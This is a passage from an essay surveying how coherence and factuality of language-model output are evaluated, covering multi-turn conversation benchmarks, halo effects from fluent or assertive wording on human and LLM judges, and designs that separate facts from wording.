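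*BooookScore* (2023) gave a language model a similar task, with eight types of error. People who checked the marked errors accepted 78.2% of the model's and 79.7% of the human annotators'. So another person may reject about a fifth of the errors that a human annotator marks. Both figures measure precision, so they do not show how many errors went unmarked.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, used a language model to find contradictions in much longer texts. They gave each system 2,000 prompts asking for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, then ran the following procedure with OpenAI's o4-mini:

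1. The model extracts passages that might conflict with others, looking separately for problems with the timeline, the characters, the fictional world, factual details and the style.
2. It compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it quotes both passages and explains the conflict.

They divided the number of errors by the length of the story, because a longer story has more opportunities for error. The table shows some of the results.

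| Model | Average length in words | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K2 | 3,227 | 0.34 | 1.30 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.45 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-4o wrote about a seventh as much, far less than requested.

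Li and colleagues conclude that most models still struggle with consistency. But the checker, o4-mini, found no errors in at least 91% of the stories by GPT-5, the best model, so GPT-5 has little room to improve on this test. Either GPT-5 hardly ever contradicts itself over 9,000 words, or o4-mini misses many of the contradictions.

The checker may also raise false alarms. In one of the examples printed as errors, a man goes to the cinema "yesterday" and tells his colleagues the next morning about "last night's movie", which is consistent. In another, a lady in Victorian London takes out an iPhone. A judge needs to know some history to see the problem, so the score partly measures factual knowledge.

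The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to the length of the story, even though doubling the length quadruples the number of pairs of statements that could conflict. Perhaps models mostly contradict things they wrote recently, or perhaps the checker rarely finds conflicts between distant passages.

### Information that arrives over several turns

Another kind of test reveals a task bit by bit and checks whether the model's answer takes account of everything the user has said, without asking anyone to rate coherence. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, built such a test from 600 existing instructions for six tasks, including programming, mathematics and summarisation. They split each instruction into pieces, and a language model playing the user revealed at most one piece per turn.

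One of the problems asks how long a boy called Jay needs to make 60 snowballs. Suppose the user first says that Jay makes 20 an hour, and the model answers "three hours". The user then adds that two melt every 15 minutes. Jay therefore gains 12 an hour, and the model has to change its answer to five hours.

The researchers tested 15 models in three conditions. On average, the models kept 95% of their score on the original instruction when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, but only 61% when the pieces arrived over several turns. The rewording therefore explains little of the loss.

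They ran each task ten times, and for each instruction they calculated two measures:

- aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

Moving from one turn to several lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. A model often solved a task in one conversation and failed it in another that contained the same information, so a single run is weak evidence of how coherent a model is.

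Laban and colleagues identify several causes. The models answered too early, guessed the missing details, and later relied too much on their own wrong answers. Repeating everything the user had said in one final message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 it scored with the original instruction.

Models released since then have the same problem. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated four of the tasks with the pieces in a more natural order.

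| Model | Complete instruction | Several turns | Several turns, with a model rewriting the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The paper gives GPT-5.2's first score as 92.7, but the model's scores on the four tasks average 91.1. GPT-5.2's score fell more than that of GPT-4o-mini, a much older and weaker model.

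Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that the models are capable enough and that the test causes part of the loss. The simulated user never objects to a wrong guess, so a model may treat the next message as approval. The last column of the table shows the results when a second model turned the conversation into one clear request before the first model answered, which recovered more than half of the loss.

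This is a fair criticism of the simulated user, since a real one would probably object. The paper's other claim, that the conversation lacks information the model needs, is harder to accept. By the last turn the user has revealed every piece, and the models Laban and colleagues tested did almost as well with the same pieces in one message as with the original instruction. Simple forgetting does not explain the loss either, since a tool that retrieved facts from earlier turns raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5.

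The loss is smaller on some other tasks. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested ten models on 750 questions that require several facts. A program searched a collection of documents at each turn. Spreading a question over several turns lowered the average score by 11.7% if the program searched with all the user's messages, and by 16.3% if it searched with only the latest one. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores but lost 5.4 points out of 100, while Gemma 4 31B, which ranked fifth on complete questions, lost 0.7.

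In this study, much of the loss came from rewording the questions. When the models answered without documents, their average score fell from 23.0 to 19.0, and 2.5 of those 4 points were lost even when all the pieces came in one message. On the other hand, the scoring favored the conversations because it counted the model's best answer from any turn, and a user would not know which answer was best.

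*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) also found that the models that performed best with complete instructions did not always decline the least over several turns. A developer who wants a coherent chatbot therefore can't choose one by its scores on single questions.

The test most like the changed booking is a programming one in which the user keeps adding or changing requirements. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it.

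In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on later ones. This comparison is less controlled because follow-up questions may be harder.

Training can apparently fix much of the problem, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to a task spread over several turns as if they had received it all at once. Each model served as its own teacher. Afterwards the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. If this works for larger models too, coherence over several turns will depend heavily on later training.

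### Whether coherence is saturating

Models have little room left to improve the relevance of their replies in short exchanges. Even in 2021, PPTOD's coherency ratings were close to the human clerk's. The best models get nearly perfect scores on MT-Bench, an older test of conversation.

Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* is a harder test. It measures whether a model can follow an instruction from the first message throughout a conversation, use details the user mentioned earlier, revise a text over several rounds, and stay consistent with its earlier replies even when the user pushes back. When the company introduced it in early 2025, the best model scored 41.4%. By spring 2026, the best score was 75.5%, from Muse Spark.

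Part of this rise may be due to how the company built the test. It kept only conversations that at least three of six leading models from 2024 had failed, which guaranteed low scores at first. It also revised 54 tasks and changed the judge in February 2026. Still, models on the same leaderboard range from 36% to 75.5%, so the test clearly separates them.

Gupta and Siegel (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, asked whether scores were levelling off at about 66%, but later models scored higher. They report large differences between the four abilities. The best score for using earlier details was 82%, while the best for revising a text was 57.5%, with an average of about 38.5%. Keeping track of changes, which the hotel booking also requires, therefore seems to be the part of coherence furthest from saturation.

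Coherence does not break down at any particular length. Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into between two and eight pieces, and both models they tested became much less reliable with only two. In Li and colleagues' stories, errors accumulated steadily over thousands of words. Very long contexts cause further problems for some models. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building websites through conversation, the context can exceed 100,000 tokens. Claude 4 Sonnet did well in early turns and much worse in later ones, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined less. Claude did better when the context was shortened, but still far worse than on single-turn tasks.

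### How far raters agree

Agreement between raters on coherence ranges from poor to good. Su and colleagues' graders agreed fairly well when given three defined levels, and so did Siro and colleagues' workers on relevance when they saw the whole conversation. The translators in Läubli and colleagues' study, who had no guidelines on how serious different errors were, had a kappa of only 0.13 to 0.32. Agrahari and colleagues' results for a yes-or-no question about coherence in Hindi show that a simple question does not guarantee agreement.

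More specific questions seem to help, at least when the judge is a language model. When Scale Labs gave LLM judges a whole conversation and asked them to evaluate the final reply, the judges agreed with experienced human raters 36% of the time. The company then had people write a yes-or-no question for each conversation that a judge could answer from the final reply alone, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contain nuts. With these questions, the judges agreed with the raters 93% of the time.

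Only the person who writes the question, not the judge, has to read the conversation. For the hotel booking, the question could be "Does the reply confirm a room for two people at the Gonville for Sunday night only?" PPTOD's reply would fail because it confirms none of these details, even though the booking was correct.

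## How fluent wording misleads judges, and how to design around it

Scores for factuality and coherence depend on judges, who may rate a text as more accurate if they find it well written. This is a halo effect, in which a general impression or one noticeable quality shifts the ratings of other qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after he found that army officers who rated a soldier highly on one trait tended to rate him highly on others.

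Premise 4 is that judges can rate factuality and coherence without being swayed by fluent wording. A high correlation between the scores does not refute it, because some systems are better at everything. To detect a halo effect, researchers have to vary the wording while keeping the facts the same, or compare the ratings with independently checked facts.

The damage depends on how much the systems differ in fluency. Suppose a share h of each truthfulness rating comes from fluency:

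rating = (1 − h) × true score + h × fluency score

If h were 0.2, the truthfulness ratings of 1.51 for PPTOD and 1.29 for SOLOIST would correspond to true scores of 1.39 and 1.12. The ratings would overstate the truthfulness of both systems and understate the gap between them, but PPTOD would still rank first.

Now suppose two systems write in a language with little available text. The first has an actual truthfulness score of 1.6 and a fluency score of 1.2, and the second has 1.5 and 1.9. Their truthfulness ratings would be 1.52 and 1.58, so the less truthful system would rank higher. A halo effect from fluency is therefore most likely to reverse a ranking when systems still differ in fluency.

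### What untrained raters notice

Readers notice a spelling mistake without effort, but they must look up a price to find out that it is wrong. Raters who earn a fixed fee per task therefore have a reason to judge by the wording. Clark, August and colleagues (2021) studied what such raters attend to in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 780 people each read five stories, news articles or recipes and guessed whether a human or a machine had written each. When the texts were a mix of human and GPT-2 writing, people were right 57.9% of the time. With GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, the figure was 49.9%, no better than chance.

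The researchers then classified the reasons raters gave in 150 responses from the GPT-3 group. About 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as grammar, spelling or style, and 25% concerned content. The rest were beliefs about what machines can write. Raters often cited the same feature for opposite conclusions. For example, some took spelling errors as a sign of a human writer, while others took them as a sign of a machine.

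Training changed what raters paid attention to more than it improved their accuracy. After three practice texts with explanations, 50% of the reasons raters gave for their judgments were about content, but their accuracy rose only to 55%.

The study is weak evidence about premise 4, because nobody asked the raters whether the texts were true. The questionnaire may also have encouraged comments on wording, because raters who weren't certain that a human had written a text were asked what they would change to make it seem more human.

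### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers read two responses at a time and mark whether each contained any of ten kinds of error, including factual errors and self-contradiction. Some pairs included a decoy, a response the same model had written to a different prompt. A decoy is irrelevant, but its statements are no less likely to be true, and workers had instructions to judge facts regardless of the prompt. They still marked decoys as factually wrong, and as self-contradictory, more often than other responses. This is a halo effect, although irrelevance caused it rather than poor wording.

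In a second experiment, the researchers varied the tone with a hidden instruction to respond either authoritatively or cautiously. To estimate the true error rates, they checked 300 responses themselves for each kind of error. By this standard, crowd workers reported too few factual errors overall, and the shortfall was larger for assertive responses and smaller for cautious ones.

The workers also reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The workers' estimates of errors hardly changed with the complexity of the language, although the researchers found fewer factual errors in the more complex responses.

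The hidden instruction changed what the models wrote about as well as their tone, so this test does not isolate the effect of wording. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. Confidence also differs from fluency, since "The Acorn may have a room" is as grammatical and readable as "The Acorn has a room".

The "camera camera camera" summary in Fabbri and colleagues' study is a more direct example. Crowd workers apparently marked it down for consistency because of its clumsy wording, but experts did not, so some raters can judge consistency separately from fluency.

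Ratings of overall quality are more vulnerable to the problem because each rater decides what counts. A separate group rated the responses from the first experiment on a scale of 1 to 5, and refusals lowered the ratings most, while factual errors lowered them much less. In the second experiment, ratings of overall quality correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68. Training a model on such ratings may make it more assertive without making it more accurate.

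*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes how fluent wording can mislead people about a whole system. The researchers fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, and crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT. But the models had copied ChatGPT's style much better than its accuracy, and more targeted tests found that they had closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that their training examples did not cover well.

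The more recent *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people may reward the surface of a text more than LLM judges do. It compared human judgments with those of six LLM judges on 2,780 responses that people had rated and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between responses from two anonymous models. In both, people gave longer responses more credit than any of the judges did. On the rated responses, people also gave more credit for writing quality than three of the judges did.

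These results are associations, and a longer response may deserve a higher rating because it contains more. On technical questions, the researchers found no significant differences between people and LLM judges, but this part of the sample was smaller. The study did not measure accuracy separately, so it cannot show whether people or LLM judges are more accurate.

### Whether LLM judges confuse fluency with accuracy

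Before researchers prompted language models to grade text, they built automatic metrics on smaller pre-trained models. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested these metrics by damaging good human-written texts and checking whether the scores fell. They also tried texts with no content. One was a "summary" consisting only of an assurance that it was coherent, consistent and relevant. UniEval, which scores summaries using a model trained to answer questions such as whether a summary is coherent, gave it 0.905 overall, compared with 0.864 for real summaries written by people.

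Perplexity failed in a similar way. Lower perplexity is supposed to mean better text, but under a large version of GPT-2, random sequences of ten very common four-word phrases had a perplexity of about 4.5, compared with 25.6 for Wikipedia paragraphs. Metrics based on probability also gave better scores to text from their own base model. The smallest GPT-2, for example, scored the output of a fine-tuned copy of itself better than that of larger versions, so researchers should avoid using the same model to write and to grade.

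A prompted LLM judge can receive a definition of one quality and instructions to score only that. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested whether such judges keep to the definition:

1. They collected 1,000 good texts, including summaries and descriptions of tables.
2. GPT-4 made 18 altered versions of each, and each alteration was meant to damage one quality.
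3. Human annotators checked a sample to confirm which scores each alteration should lower.
4. An LLM judge scored the original and the altered text on one criterion at a time.

The table shows how far some of GPT-3.5's average scores fell. One version of the instructions describes a scale from 1 to 5.

| Alteration | Fluency | Coherence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 0.69 |
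| Words in the wrong order | 2.97 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.49 |
| Plausible invented details | 0.27 | 0.22 | 1.01 |
| A negated statement | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

Spelling mistakes lowered the faithfulness score by more than a negated statement did. In the printed example, Josh plans to call Brian after work in the source, but the altered summary states that he will not. A judge that scores this way could prefer the negated summary to a correct one with bad spelling.

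The confusion was stronger in the opposite direction. Conflicting facts lowered the fluency score by 2.80, although the altered sentences were well written. A low fluency score from such a judge may therefore reflect a factual error instead of poor writing, and a researcher cannot tell which from the score alone.

GPT-4 detected more of the relevant damage, but irrelevant damage also affected its scores more. Prometheus, an open model trained to grade text, did worst on both counts. Telling a judge to rely only on the given criterion, to list the relevant problems before scoring, or to check its score afterwards brought small, inconsistent improvements.

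These judges are now old, and some evidence from 2026 is more encouraging. In a study by Kochelka and colleagues, the judge gave Upper Sorbian text from the largest models high scores for faithfulness but much lower scores for fluency. The judge was not given the source facts when it scored fluency, which made the two qualities harder to confuse.

Published comparisons with human ratings look worse. Yang and colleagues collected results from 70 papers that had used both human and LLM judges, and found moderately high correlations for overall quality but median correlations of around 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence. A ceiling effect may be part of the reason, because correlations tend to be low when nearly every text gets the same score. The low figure for fluency could mean that LLM judges are poor at rating it, that there was little variation to detect, or both.

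### How the wording of the question changes the score

An LLM judge's score also depends on how the researcher phrases the request. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had a language model write four paraphrases of each existing judging prompt they used. For example, "Is the response understandable?" became a question about whether the response was clear and easy to comprehend. Human annotators mostly agreed that the versions described the same task.

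A judge's scores had a kappa of 0.89 when it received the same prompt five times, but an average kappa of 0.40 when it received five paraphrased versions. The paper's headline figure of 0.24 apparently also includes disagreement between models. Ten people who worked from the same sets of instructions reached 0.80, so paraphrasing affected them much less.

The prompts about whether a reply is understandable come closest to measuring fluency, and their kappa averaged 0.31. This probably overstates the problem, because a few disagreements lower kappa sharply when nearly every answer is "yes". The original prompt gave the majority's answer in 94.7% of cases across all the yes-or-no questions, but in only 44% on scales with more points.

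The rephrasing also changed how judges ranked four models on several tasks. Rank positions changed in 40% of the comparisons between prompts for summary quality and in 43% for short factual answers, but never in a test of everyday dialogue. Some of the models may have been so close that small changes in score swapped their ranks.

Averaging the scores from all five prompt versions improved agreement with human ratings. On three datasets with public ratings, the correlation was 0.42 to 0.49 for the original prompts and 0.54 or 0.55 for the averages. But averaging removes only the variation between prompts. If all five versions lead the judge to score confident wording higher, the average will have the same bias.

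### Designs that separate facts from wording

A rater who first reads the database entry and notes the price and date has facts to compare the reply with before forming an impression of it. In Hosking and colleagues' study, workers read the instructions and the list of error types before the responses, and the halo effect still appeared. So raters probably need both the criteria and the relevant facts in advance.

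None of these experiments varied the order in which raters saw the evidence and the text. The closest support comes from Scale Labs, whose LLM judges agreed with people much more often when someone had written a specific question about each conversation beforehand. Those questions were narrower as well as written earlier, so the result does not show how much the order matters.

Evaluators can also give each judge only one criterion. This is not enough by itself, because the judges in Hu, Gao and colleagues' study scored one criterion at a time and still mixed them up. It should work better if the judge also lacks the material needed to score the other criteria. For example, a judge who has not seen the database can't lower a reply's fluency score for a price that doesn't match the database. This is harder to do for factuality, because a judge has to read a reply's wording to check it.

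Checking claims one at a time partly solves this, because every system's claims are rewritten in the same plain style. For example, "As our guests will happily confirm, the Acorn naturally offers free parking" becomes "The Acorn offers free parking", so the checker no longer sees the confident tone.

However, the splitting has to preserve expressions of doubt. If "The Acorn may offer free parking" also becomes "The Acorn offers free parking", a cautious system will lose marks for a claim it did not make. The method also doesn't help judge coherence, because it removes the order of the sentences and the connections between them.

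Another option is to have raters mark the exact words that are wrong and give a reason. This makes it harder to lower a text's score on a general impression, as the crowd workers did with decoys. But when raters trust a confident text, their usual mistake is to overlook its errors. Marking helps only if it forces them to check every statement, including the ones that look fine.

Statistical control leaves the rating task unchanged and corrects the scores afterwards. The researcher fits an equation such as

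rating = a − b × errors + c × assertiveness

where "errors" is the number of factual errors that a careful check found in the text. If c is above zero, assertive texts get higher ratings than equally accurate cautious ones. Suppose c is 0.3, and two systems have average ratings of 4.1 and 3.9 and average assertiveness of 4 and 3. Adjusting both to an assertiveness of 3.5 gives 3.95 and 4.05, which reverses the order.

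The correction depends on the careful check, because without it the equation cannot separate a bias towards assertive texts from a real tendency of such texts to be more accurate. Length raises the same problem, because a long answer may get a high rating for containing more useful facts. In that case, an evaluator who removes the whole effect of length would penalise the better system.

Maia Polo and colleagues use a related equation to bring LLM judges' scores closer to human ones. They treat the LLM judge's underlying score as a multiple of the human score plus the effects of features such as length. With some human ratings, they can estimate these effects and subtract them. Even a simpler version without the features, fitted to 20 to 320 human ratings, predicted people's judgments better than the LLM judge's raw scores did.

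This method is useful if human preference is the goal. But it also carries any halo effect in the human ratings into the corrected score, so if the goal is factuality, evaluators should fit it to ratings from experts who have checked the facts.

Before relying on a group of judges, evaluators can measure the halo effect. They write four versions of each reply, combining true or false content with polished or clumsy wording. In the hotel example, the false versions might give the price as £50 instead of £60, and the clumsy ones might contain two grammatical errors. Each judge sees only one version of each reply. If judges accept more of the false replies when the wording is polished, fluency is affecting their scores for truth.

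If judges miss 30% of the errors in clumsy replies and 40% in polished ones, evaluators would need about 350 independent judgments of false replies in each style to detect the difference reliably. They can give the same replies to people and to LLM judges, which would also show which group the wording affects more.

### What an average conceals

Even if judges score every quality correctly, fluency can distort the result when researchers combine the scores. Averaging Su and colleagues' four scores gives 1.80 for PPTOD and 1.67 for SOLOIST, a gap of 0.13. Without fluency, the averages are 1.73 and 1.57, a gap of 0.16. Including fluency raises both averages, and it narrows the gap because the two systems are almost equally fluent.

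The smaller gap is not necessarily harder to detect. If every reply had the same fluency score, including that score would reduce the random variation in the averages by the same proportion as the gap, so the study would need no more ratings. The smaller gap matters when someone compares it with a fixed threshold. For example, a developer who switches systems only for an improvement of at least 0.15 would switch based on the average of the three scores but not the average of all four.

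The distortion is greater when the more fluent system is worse in other ways. In Tan and colleagues' study of news stories, GPT-2 scored 0.46 higher than BART on whole-passage coherence but 0.17 lower on fluency. Averaging the two scores puts GPT-2 ahead by less than 0.15.

An average also weights every quality equally. On Su and colleagues' scale, "Acorn have room free in Friday night, it cost £60" loses one point for fluency, and a well-written reply with a partly unsupported fact loses one for truthfulness. The two replies get the same average, although the second could cost the user money. Researchers can avoid this by reporting each quality separately and requiring every system to reach a minimum level of fluency.

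A single rating of overall quality has the same fault, and readers also do not know how much weight each kind of error received. Hosking and colleagues had to estimate the weights from the error annotations, and found that factual errors counted for little.

### Whether practice has changed

Researchers now pay more attention to faithfulness. Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, searched 24,291 papers on text generation from 1952 to 2025 for evaluation terms. Among papers with a human evaluation, the share that mentioned faithfulness rose from 1.7% in 2015 to 29.8% in 2025, while mentions of fluency and grammaticality became less common. A keyword search cannot show how carefully researchers measured faithfulness or whether they guarded against a halo effect.

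The methods have changed less. Over the same decade, the share of human evaluations that had raters mark errors in the text rose from 3.7% to 8.0%, and the share that used Likert scales rose from 13.8% to 28.7%. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, reports that more evaluations now have knowledgeable people annotate specific problems. The counts support this, but Likert scales are still more than three times as common as error marking.

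The two large surveys disagree about whether human evaluation is becoming less common. Yang and colleagues started from 14,171 papers and found a decline. Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek found no trend, with the share staying between 34% and 42% every year since 2018. Yang and colleagues covered four conferences and kept only the 30 most common tasks, so the surveys did not count the same things. Their decline in 2025 is only just statistically significant after they control for task and conference.

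Their figures for LLM judges differ much more. Yang and colleagues found them in 46% of papers from 2025. The keyword search found them in 224 papers that year, roughly one in eight. Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek describe their counts of methods as a conservative lower bound, so the true share is probably well above one in eight.

Both surveys found that over 60% of the papers with an LLM judge also had a human evaluation, so LLM judges have not simply replaced people. But of the 433 papers in which Yang and colleagues found both, only 59% reported comparing them. Most of the others had measured at least one quality with both kinds of judge and could have compared the scores. Yang and colleagues recommend checking an LLM judge against people separately for each quality. Good agreement on overall quality can hide poor agreement on factuality.

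Reiter argues that readability ratings are less useful because text from language models is almost always fluent, and that researchers should more often measure what happens when people use a system. He cites a 2026 medical study in which language models responded well to health problems when they received a written description or talked to a simulated patient. They did much worse with real people, who often described their problems confusingly, and no rating of the models' text would have revealed this.

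To compare two versions of a hotel-booking system, a developer could assign users to them at random and count how many in each group end up with the wrong room or dates. A wrong booking is still wrong however polished the wording is, so this measure avoids the halo effect. A satisfaction survey would reintroduce the effect, because users would be judging the conversation as well as the result.

Such trials need a working product and many users. If one version gets 2% of bookings wrong and the other 3%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 3,800 bookings with each version. The result would also not show whether the system misunderstood the request, recorded it wrongly or described the booking badly, so developers would still need separate measures of factuality and coherence.
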